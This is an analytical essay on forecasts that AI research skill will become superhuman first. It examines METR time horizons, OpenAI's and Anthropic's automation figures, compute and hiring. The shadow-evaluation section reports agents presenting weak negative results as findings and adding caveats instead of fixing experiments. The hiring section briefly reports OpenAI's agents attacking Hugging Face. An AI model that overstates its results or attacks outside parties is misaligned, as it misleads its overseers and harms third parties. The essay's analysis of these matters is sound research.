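The evaluation-design result is more relevant to the order claim, because designing a good evaluation is itself AI research. It is evidence against treating a long software horizon as a long research horizon. But a result of zero doesn't show how far the models fell short, and "useful to METR" is a demanding standard that may depend on knowing what METR has already tried. The result also doesn't show whether AI is further behind in research than in strategy or persuasion, which need judgement too. If AI is equally poor at judgement in every domain, these skills could all arrive later but in the same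 order.

METR's suite can't be used to compare hacking with AI research, because it combines cybersecurity, software engineering and machine learning tasks in one horizon. The UK AI Security Institute tracks cyber tasks separately, and in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, it found progress running ahead of the earlier trend. METR's mostly software-based horizon has also grown faster since 2024, and the Institute puts the recent doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. The cyber result alone would favour the forecast that hacking matures first, but faster growth in both skills is about as likely if research comes first, so it should hardly change the odds between the two forecasts. Only a difference between the two growth rates that is larger than their margins of error would be evidence for either.

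### A lead in level and a lead in growth

A domain can lead another by having a longer time horizon today or one that doubles faster. In METR's 2025 comparison, software had a much longer horizon than computer use, but its horizon was not clearly doubling faster. Compared with Tesla's self-driving, software's horizon was both longer and doubling faster.

When time horizons in two domains grow at the same rate, the leading domain stays ahead by a fixed amount of time. The 50-fold gap between software and computer use amounted to about two years. The length of the lead matters for the research-first forecast because superhuman research skill would need time to improve the other skills before they matured by themselves. Two years would leave room for a strong feedback loop to have an effect, but two months would leave very little, and research skill could then become superhuman first without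 the order mattering much.

The forecasts imply different patterns in how long time horizons are and how fast they grow. On a research-first trajectory, AI research has the longest horizon, and that horizon grows at least as fast as the others until research skill becomes superhuman. If that skill then carries over, horizons in the other domains should start to double faster, so research may lose its lead in growth just as the forecast is coming true. If compute and experiments limit progress, growth should not speed up for long in any domain, though research might well have the longest horizon. If wide automation comes first, horizons for ordinary office tasks should stay close to those for research in both length and growth. Those who worry about hacking would expect its horizon to be longer than research's already, or to grow fast enough to catch up in time.

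Whether a skill catches up "in time" depends on the time horizon it has to reach. As an invented example, suppose research has a horizon of 16 hours that doubles every six months, while hacking has a horizon of four hours that doubles every four months. Hacking starts two doublings behind and gains 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12 of a doubling each month, so it catches up after 24 months, when both horizons are 256 hours. Research would reach any threshold below that first.

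| Months from now | Research horizon | Hacking horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 4 hours |
| 12 | 64 hours | 32 hours |
| 24 | 256 hours | 256 hours |
| 36 | 1,024 hours | 2,048 hours |

If both skills become dangerous or transformative at a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, research reaches that threshold first, after 20 months against 21 for hacking. If the threshold is 1,000 hours, hacking reaches it first, after 32 months against 36. On these trends, the order therefore depends on a threshold that nobody has measured and that may differ between the two skills. A break-in that takes a skilled person a week could do great damage, while a research programme that changes the field may take years.

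The crossing date is also very sensitive to errors in the hacking estimates. If the true hacking horizon were 2.3 times longer, a difference of 1.2 doublings, the curves would cross after about 10 months instead of 24. If it were 2.3 times shorter, they would cross after 38 months. If the hacking doubling time were 10% longer, at 4.4 months, they would cross after 33 months.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error in human completion times as large as the spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people who attempted a task and failed raised horizons by 28–47%. METR's original method for software tasks ignores those failures,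 partly because many people failed for reasons that do not apply to models, such as a lack of effort.

An error in the human times that affects every model equally does not change the growth rate within a domain, but it can distort comparisons between domains because different people were timed in each. METR's software times come from paid professionals, while some of the mathematics times come from a single employee. An apparent lead of a factor of two or three could therefore be due entirely to differences between the people timed.

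Growth rates are safer to compare, but they also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were largely the same. A difference of that size between research and hacking might also come from the tasks. The five-fold difference between software and Tesla's driving in 2025 is too large to explain that way.

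### How horizons can mislead

The AI Futures Project calls METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. That may be right, since most other benchmarks have no unit that carries over from one model generation to the next. But much of the extrapolation depends on very few tasks. The January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them and used estimates for the other 26. ErnestScribbler also raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, whose times would make those tasks look too short. The true horizons of the latest models would then be longer than reported, and the real doubling time would be shorter. Only METR's unpublished data could settle this.

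Another bias makes models look better than they are. METR's testers come to each task without knowing the project, as a new hire would. A model with a two-hour horizon can do what such a person does in two hours, but an employee who knows the code might finish the same work much sooner. Naam cites estimates that the difference could be as much as tenfold. The effect probably varies between domains. It disappears in mathematics contests, where nobody has prior context, but a political strategist's value may come largely from knowing the people involved. A model with the same measured horizon in both domains would be much closer to replacing the mathematician.

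METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and a program that checks the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. METR said in 2025 that it did not know whether the gap would stay the same or widen as models improve.

Naam thinks the gap between time horizons on benchmarks and on real work is widening. He took the usual relation between the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's 80% horizon, in which five index points correspond to one doubling, and projected it to current models. The projected horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents achieved on the company's own work and 41 times as long as those at Google. Some of that gap comes from the projection, since the 80% horizon on METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview was four hours, or 15 times OpenAI's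 16 minutes, although OpenAI's agents may have used stronger models by October. The gap is also smaller at a 50% success rate, since OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks that month. Still, if horizons are growing more slowly on real work than on benchmarks, METR's curve overstates how quickly research skill is approaching the human level. Whether research skill will become superhuman first also depends on whether real persuasion or hacking falls equally far behind its benchmarks, and the figures from OpenAI and Google cover only their own internal work.

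Benchmarks disproportionately cover skills at which AI does well. People build them from tasks that are cheap to run and score, and companies can use reinforcement learning to train AI on the same kind of task. METR adds that researchers may choose domains where they expect progress soon. Its 2025 finding that time horizons were growing exponentially in every domain it studied is therefore weaker evidence about skills without benchmarks. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that none of METR's domains covered.

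Reinforcement learning may also make software's faster growth in time horizons temporary. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of companies' compute. If that happens, growth in easily scored skills may fall back towards the rate in other domains. A slowdown in coding in 2027 would then be better evidence of how companies had been training their models than of the limits of AI research.

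The weakest inference is from software skill to research skill. METR pointed out in 2025 that when AI automates its own research probably depends on the last skills it acquires. The relevant comparison is therefore between the essential AI research skill that AI is slowest to acquire and the skills a rival field needs. METR's main chart mostly shows one of the skills AI acquires fastest. Its November tasks are a better guide to the slowest, though their graphs are less impressive.

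### The missing comparison

A set of matched tasks in AI research, persuasion, strategy and laboratory science would test the claim that AI research skill will become superhuman first. Each field would need tasks that take an experienced person an hour, a day and a week. The people doing the tasks would have to know their setting equally well in every field, and independent experts would judge the results without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them. Repeating the test with two or three generations of models would show how fast time horizons are growing in each field, as well as how long they are.

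Time horizons would be hard to measure in some fields. The result of a business strategy may take years to appear, so judges would have to rate the plan, and an AI that writes persuasively might earn high marks for a bad one. Laboratory science needs hands or robots, which makes it hard to separate poor thinking from poor equipment, as with the mouse clicks in OSWorld. For persuasion, task length may be the wrong measure, because a horizon reflects which human tasks a model can complete but not whether it does them better than people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat elite debaters in conversations of about 14 minutes. A time-horizon chart would place that far below the 16 hours for software, even though the AI was better than any group of people it faced.

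METR's 2025 test would help identify domains where the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. The test excluded benchmarks on which, for most models, doubling the task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. If persuasion or strategy failed that test, researchers could still compare how often judges who didn't know which was which preferred the AI's work to an expert's at each task length.

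If AI beat experts on most week-long AI research tasks, including deciding what to study, but on few week-long tasks in strategy or laboratory science, that would strongly support the claim that AI research skill will become superhuman first. If AI beat experts only on the coding parts of research and was as bad at choosing experiments as at choosing strategies, the long software time horizons of 2026 would be evidence of little more than coding skill.

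## How much AI research agents complete inside the laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish estimates of the share of their research that AI agents do. The estimates cover real work, including the vague requests and faulty tools that benchmarks leave out, so they are more direct evidence about the feedback claim than time horizons are. But each company chooses what to count and uses its own AI to grade the results.

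### What OpenAI counts as success

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents were finishing a larger share of research tasks by themselves. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

OpenAI described its method in a September post. An AI agent examines researchers' sessions with coding agents and classifies each task as a success or a failure. The company sorts the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so much of the work is engineering. OpenAI updated the method for November, so the two sets of figures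 can't safely be combined.

Leaving out unclear outcomes could distort the success rate a great deal. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 40 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear. The September method would give a success rate of 50%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The unclear cases may also include much of the work that matters most for the research-first forecast, because it is easier to tell whether code runs than whether an experiment was worth running.

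Success varies widely with the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| *Particular tasks* | |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
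| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |
| *Broad categories, August to October* | |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |

The figure for monitoring may overstate the agents' skill. If most training runs go well, an agent that reports no problem will usually be right, so the few runs that go wrong are the test of its skill. Some evidence that doesn't depend on an AI grader supports the figure for technical questions. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of OpenAI's main internal support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people whose experiments had failed.

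OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could meet this definition without finishing most such tasks. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention, and according to the November estimate, agents working alone still failed at about two-thirds of tasks of that length.

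### Whether success doubled or stayed flat

OpenAI's first chart covered success rates from January to July. OpenAI described these rates as generally rising, but in September Naam read them as flat. After the November report, Naam found that the agents' 80% horizon had grown far more slowly between June and October than expected from METR's chart.

A success rate that doubles and an 80% horizon that hardly moves can both be right. To see why, put OpenAI's two groups of tasks at their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draw METR's S-shaped curve through the two success rates for each month. The curves imply these horizons:

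| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

This calculation is rough, and the 80% values are extrapolated well below the shortest tasks used. Still, the October value is close to Naam's estimate of 16 minutes, which he reached after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. Ambiguous or impossible requests lower the 80% horizon far more than the 50% one. If a tenth of all requests are impossible, an agent that completes every possible task succeeds 90% of the time, and its success rate falls to 80% if it fails one in nine of the possible tasks.

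The horizon that matters depends on how serious a failure would be. An agent that succeeds half the time is useful to a researcher who can check its result in a minute, but nobody would leave an expensive training run to it. On this evidence, agents improved quickly at work that people can easily check and slowly at work that people need to trust. "Flat" is therefore too strong a description of 2026 as a whole. Naam's argument is stronger against forecasts that agents will soon run long projects unattended.

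### Epoch's task list and Anthropic's index

OpenAI measures whether agents succeed at the tasks people give them. Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI to measure how large a part AI plays in all of the company's research.

Economists who study automation often start from O\*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. Its entry for computer and information scientists is too general to use here. One of its "tasks", for example, is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software. In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho proposed a list of more than sixty tasks for AI laboratories, in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. They split a task in two wherever AI might plausibly take over the parts at very different times, and they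 took particular care with tasks that need taste, because people disagree most about those.

The three researchers then rated how far AI had automated each task on a scale from 0 to 5. They call the ratings quite subjective. Anthropic applied the same scale to its own work for its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026.

| Level | AI's part in the work | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026 |
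|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | None, or help with parts of a task that a person drives | Under 10% |
| 3, "collaborates" | Large parts of the task, under close human direction | Over 64% |
| 4, "leads" | Most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises | 26% |
| 5, "autonomous" | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | None |

The share at level 4 had been below 1% in February. Some press reports give a figure of 90% for work on which Claude collaborates, but Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* makes clear that this includes the 26% that Claude leads. "Leads" means less here than it usually does, because a person still decides that the task is worth doing, corrects the work along the way and approves the result.

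The rise from almost nothing to a quarter looks dramatic partly because level 4 is a threshold. If all the work that Claude led in August had been at level 3 in February, and nothing else had changed, the average rating would have risen by only about a quarter of a level. The step from close direction to supervision matters to the people doing the work, but a modest improvement in the model can move many tasks across that threshold at about the same time.

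Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. A rater that is always too generous would inflate every month's figure, but it would probably have found more than 1% in February. Changes in the records are a bigger threat to the trend. For example, if agents began to post more of their own work in Slack during the spring, even a consistent rater would have seen more of it. Raters outside Anthropic could test for this by rating a random sample of tasks from both months without knowing which month each came from.

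### Two research questions given to agents

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research questions, which neither company's figures cover. They used a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for Anthropic's models, further credit for computing, and web access. It could not look up the answer because nobody had published it. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any submission.

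The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections. The reviewers were confident in their judgement and scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, though one paper earned 3 out of 4 for originality.

The agents proposed research directions that closely resembled those of the original authors, so this was not their main weakness. They tested these ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They also sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of doing better experiments.

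So the models could recognise poor research but not repair it. On this evidence, "research taste", which people in this debate often treat as one ability, has at least two parts, and they may improve at different times.

The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. These biases would matter most for a borderline paper, though, and neither paper was borderline. The original authors had also worked for months, so a skilled person with six days might have failed too. But lack of time doesn't explain much of the result, because both agents stopped with hours left and less than half of their model credit spent. When Kirgis and colleagues gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared. The larger doubt is how long the result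 will stay true, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since the study.

Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan had already argued that AI will change the world slowly, so a reader might suspect them of setting a hard test. But the usual alternative, blind peer review, is easy to pass by submitting many papers. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance to announce.

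### Who has the ideas

OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind its recent models came from. They credited people with all the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers in pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

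This evidence is a handful of recollections, and people are poor judges of where an idea came from in a long conversation. They may give too much credit to themselves or, since their company sells Codex, to the tool. Even so, the research-first forecast depends on this kind of change, which appeared between two models released about ten weeks apart. Most of the researchers thought they were still better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing. One of them had no confidence that the advantage in choosing ideas would last.

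Outside bodies describe a similar division of labour. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published at the end of November, says that in some projects AI systems propose and test their own ideas while people set the priorities and judge the results. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a co-founder of the company quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

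### How the figures can mislead

Researchers delegate the easiest tasks first, and they keep changing what they delegate. Suppose they delegate two kinds of task, and agents complete 79% of one kind and 25% of the other. If the easier kind grew from 10% to 40% of requests, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI acknowledges that such a shift may explain part of its gain. But it also noted in September that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before, which would make real progress look smaller. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of the bias, because a three-hour task can be easy or hard. A laboratory could avoid the bias by keeping a fixed set of past requests and running every new model on them.

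The list of tasks also changes. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo that summarises an experiment, which may become unnecessary if AI systems share results another way. New tasks appear too, such as checking the work of a dozen agents. A company that includes this checking in its list will report less automation than one that doesn't, even if the two work identically. If AI comes to do research differently from humans, a list of human tasks could miss most of what it does.

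Even an accurate share is a poor measure of how much faster research gets, because the work that people still do may limit the speed-up. If the 26% of work that Claude leads had once taken 26% of researchers' time and now took none, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35 times, unless the other work also got faster. Checking the agent's work reduces the gain further. Suppose a task takes a person six hours, an agent succeeds at it 35% of the time, and the person needs an hour to find out whether it has. Trying the agent first then takes an average of 1 + 0.65 × 6 = 4.9 hours of the person's time, a saving of less than a fifth. If checking takes two hours, the saving almost disappears. According to TechRadar, researchers at OpenAI report that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

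AI's apparent share of the work at Google depends heavily on the measure. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field, reports that AI writes more than 75% of the company's production code, but that only 11.9% of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) involved little human interaction. These figures don't conflict, but the first alone would make Google's engineers seem far less busy than they are.

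Finally, the companies decide what to publish. OpenAI has given monthly success rates, Google DeepMind has given a similar chart for a single period, and Naam complains that Anthropic has released nothing as detailed. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the 25% along with the 79%, since a company interested only in advertising would have left out the lower figure. Independent accounts are uncommon. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, described an October report on the laboratories' automation efforts as a rare look inside.

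### What would favour a research-first trajectory

The gains so far are mostly in engineering, and almost every forecast predicted those. For research skill to become superhuman first, agents must also get better at choosing and judging ideas. OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning, one of Epoch's categories, was still a minimal fraction of its agents' output. If that fraction grew during 2027 and researchers usually accepted the plans, that would be real support for the claim that research skill will come first. It would also be real support if agents were tested in a new round of shadow evaluations on a dozen or more papers, and the original authors accepted a good share of the work. At Anthropic, deciding and designing would have to reach level 4 to provide such evidence, since a rise from 26% to 60% could come entirely from building and running.

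The forecast would become less likely if agents came to build and run nearly all the experiments but people still made the important choices through several generations of models. It would also become less likely if long tasks kept needing human intervention about as often as they do now. One year of either result wouldn't be enough to reject the forecast, because agents may develop judgement later than their other skills.

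Better judgement in agents would not settle whether research skill will become superhuman first unless other skills lagged behind. OpenAI reports that agent use has grown faster among its researchers than among its other teams, but this is weak evidence because companies build coding agents for the kind of work researchers do. OpenAI could make a fairer comparison by publishing agents' success rates for its finance, legal and security teams, using the same grader and task lengths as for research. If agents did as well on those teams' work as on research, and improved as fast, research skill would have little or no lead.

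## Compute for internal agents, research hiring and the balance between them

An AI company must divide a limited supply of chips between its customers, experiments, training runs and internal agents. A chip can't earn money from a customer while it runs an agent for a researcher, so a company that keeps moving chips to internal agents probably believes that the agents help its research, and acting on that belief costs far more than announcing it. But this spending is only indirect evidence of what the agents achieve. The company's belief may be mistaken, managers may copy their rivals, and researchers who don't pay for their agents have little reason to limit how much they use them.

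### Three measures of allocation

Chan and colleagues define three metrics that describe how a laboratory divides its resources.

The distribution of compute usage is how much computing goes to each activity: training stages, evaluation, experiments, serving customers, and internal inference (running finished models for the company's own staff). If AI takes over more of the research, internal inference should grow relative to compute for serving customers. If both triple, the increase may only reflect the company's growth.

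Researcher headcount covers the number and seniority of AI researchers on each team, excluding product, sales and legal staff. Chan and colleagues would also track how unevenly researchers perform, using salaries or compute budgets as rough measures. Powerful tools might widen the gap between people who use them well and those who don't.

The capital share is compute's share of research spending:

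capital share = compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending.

A laboratory that spends $6 billion on research compute, $3 billion on researchers and $1 billion on other research costs has a capital share of 60%. If it adds $5 billion of compute, the share rises to 11/15, or 73%, whether the new chips run agents or experiments. The capital share is therefore a poor way to distinguish between the two main forecasts, because it rises if agents replace people and also if experiments are the bottleneck and the laboratory pays for more of them. Larger training runs, more expensive chips and waste can raise it too. Only a breakdown of how the laboratory uses its compute can show which explanation is right.

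### Agent use at OpenAI

OpenAI values its researchers' use of coding agents at the prices it charges outside customers. The table combines figures from its September and November posts with September levels from TechRadar.

| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | Over $600 | Over $7,000 | About 12 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 | 7 |
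| October | $2,400 | $23,000 | 10 |

Median coding-agent use at OpenAI rose by 62% from September to October, and use at the 90th percentile rose by 105%. Emberson analysed the data for Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, and estimated the doubling time by fitting trend lines whose slope could change partway. The growth began well before August. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), median use in the research department, measured by how much text the models produced, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, which is almost six doublings in seven months.

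OpenAI describes its heaviest users as pulling further ahead, which would fit the widening gap that Chan and colleagues suggest watching for. The ratio widened between September and October but was wider still in August, so these three readings don't establish a trend.

Before June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By October, each researcher's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, Infobae reports. More than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at peak times, and more than a tenth had at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

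Between November and June, agent use at OpenAI also grew 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. It grew fastest in research, but coding agents suit research work especially well, and the growth in the legal department suggests that agents are useful outside research too.

### How laboratories divide their compute

Internal agents use a small part of an AI company's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024.

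Customers' share of compute therefore rose, which is the opposite of what a shift towards automated research would produce. But the amount of compute for research did not fall. Even if OpenAI had given all its 2024 capacity to R&D, half of its 2025 capacity would be more than twice that amount. The figures also mostly predate the surge in agent use, so they are more useful as a baseline for 2026 than as evidence against the research-first forecast.

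Epoch AI found that final training runs take a small share of research spending at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, as well as at OpenAI. A leading company has many plausible ideas to test at scale, while a follower can see what works for the leaders and skip many of the experiments. A fall in the share spent on experiments could therefore mean that a company has begun to copy its rivals. Spending is also an imperfect measure of computing, because experiments may use chips less efficiently than final training runs and so yield fewer calculations per dollar.

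Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, based on press reports of the company's own projections. About $4.1 billion went on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. Epoch could not separate staff costs from the remaining $2.9 billion, so Anthropic's exact capital share is unknown. Even if the whole remainder went on research staff, the share would be 4.1 / 7.0, or 59%. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026), which reproduces Epoch's figures, reports that Z.ai devoted 58% of all its spending to R&D compute in the first half of 2025, so its capital share was at least that high. Agents did little of the research at that time. A high capital share is therefore normal in this industry and is not by itself a sign of automation.

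Comparisons between companies are risky because their accounting differs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to their cloud customers. Anthropic counts all the revenue from these sales and pays for the chips, while OpenAI, until 2026, counted only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says its estimates follow each company's own treatment, so the share of OpenAI's compute attributed to customers would be larger under Anthropic's rules. The totals are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% range for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 is 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, so an outsider could easily miss it if the company moved a tenth of its chips to internal agents.

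### What researchers would give up for agents

OpenAI asked people in its research organisation what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. The survey had 101 respondents.

The answer about headcount implies a rough uplift. If a team's output is proportional to its headcount, 60% of the team with agents can match the whole team without them only if agents multiply each person's output by 1 / 0.6 = 1.67. The true figure would be lower if teams could choose to lose their least productive members. It would be higher if respondents assumed they could fall back on last year's agents, because their answer would then leave out the help those agents give.

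Taken together, the two answers also say something about the compute bottleneck. Respondents would part with a smaller fraction of their compute than of their colleagues, so they consider a given percentage of compute more valuable. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1, the answers fit a formula in which labour has a weight of 0.41 and compute 0.59:

1.67^0.41 × 0.7^0.59 = 1.

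The left side is research output with agents and 30% less compute, relative to output with no agents and full compute. If compute were already the only limit on research, extra labour of any kind would add almost nothing, and no team should give up 30% of its compute to keep its agents. The survey is therefore some evidence against the most extreme form of the bottleneck argument.

It isn't strong evidence, because nobody had to make the trade. Three months is also a short time, and teams that had organised their work around agents would suffer badly from suddenly losing them but might adapt within a year. And a researcher thinking about the team's next experiment may not notice that the whole laboratory is short of chips.

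In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer paired with a model from 2024, according to Infobae. This suggests that agents compete most directly with mid-career engineers. However, the question did not include the cost of each option, and a company can have both the engineer and the new model.

### Why hiring is hard to read

A company can easily count its staff, and Chan and colleagues point out that outsiders can estimate headcount from sites such as LinkedIn. Changes in headcount are harder to interpret. A laboratory might shrink its research staff because agents do the work or because it has run out of money. It might expand because agents have failed to replace anyone or because they have made each researcher more valuable.

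Documented working time on safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77% from January to September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area at the company. Some of the increase came from new hires and the rest from researchers who moved from other work, so OpenAI was still recruiting in at least one area while agent use multiplied. Growth sped up after July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, so the increase probably reflects a new priority more than any change in what agents can do.

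In a simple model, the same improvement in AI can increase or decrease hiring. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, and the last one it hired adds exactly as much value as they cost. Uplift then doubles, so each researcher does twice as much work. Let b measure how fast returns diminish, so that whenever total research work doubles, the value of one more unit of work falls to 2^(−b) of what it was.

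1. If the staff stays at 100, the amount of work doubles and each further unit is worth 2^(−b) as much.
2. Each researcher supplies twice as many units, so the value of the last researcher changes by a factor of 2 × 2^(−b) = 2^(1−b).
3. If this factor is above 1, the company gains by hiring. If it is below 1, the company gains by cutting. It stops when the last researcher is again worth exactly what they cost, which happens at 100 × 2^((1−b)/b) researchers.

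| How fast returns diminish (b) | Value of the last researcher, relative to cost, if staff stays at 100 | Most profitable number of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (slowly) | 1.41 | 200 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 2 (quickly) | 0.50 | 71 |

The most profitable number of researchers depends heavily on what agents cost. If agents raised the cost of employing each researcher by half, that number would fall from 200 to 89 in the top row. The company would then cut staff even though returns diminished slowly.

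Returns diminish quickly when researchers are waiting for experiments, because better coders can't do much with the same number of results. The compute view would therefore predict falling headcount during a boom in agent use, though the fall could be mistaken for proof that automation is succeeding. On a research-first trajectory, headcount might well rise for some time. The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, whom Chan and colleagues cite, argue that human labour can gain value before full automation, because people concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do. Their model stops applying once agents can work without people, because more uplift would then give companies no reason to hire.

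Job advertisements and pay can help distinguish these cases. A company can stop advertising for programmers long before its headcount falls, and postings by role would show whether it now wants people who direct research instead. Headcount depends on supply as well as demand, so if salaries for senior researchers rise while their number stays the same, laboratories probably want more of them than they can find. If pay and postings both fall while the company is buying more chips, automation or a shortage of experiments is a better explanation than a shortage of cash.

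### What distorts the figures

The $2,400 a day is a list price, and OpenAI's own cost is probably lower. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed what it pays to run this work. As a rough guide, Anthropic's reported gross margin for 2025 was 40%, so each dollar of revenue cost it about 60 cents in computing. At the same ratio, computing for OpenAI's median researcher would cost about $1,440 a day. But when a company doesn't have enough chips for all its paying customers, each internal agent displaces a sale, and the list price is then a good measure of the revenue the company gives up.

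Heavy use may also be wasteful. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens every day* lists Microsoft among a growing number of companies that are cracking down on "tokenmaxxing", or using as much AI as possible whether or not it helps. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.) A researcher with 16 agents may have 16 useful jobs for them, or may have given all 16 the same hard problem in the hope that one would solve it. Running time doesn't show whether an agent spent the night making progress or repeating the same mistake. Agents still fail at most of the longer tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them.

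Spending on tokens can hide growth in the use of internal agents. If the price halves and researchers use twice as many tokens, spending doesn't change. The share of chips used for internal agents can also hide growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, because each chip now handles more agent work. If a company's capacity grew at those rates and it kept the same share of its chips for internal agents, they would do 4.6 times as much work. Moving to a more expensive model, by contrast, raises spending even if the agents do no more work. Spending, token use and the share of chips are therefore most informative together.

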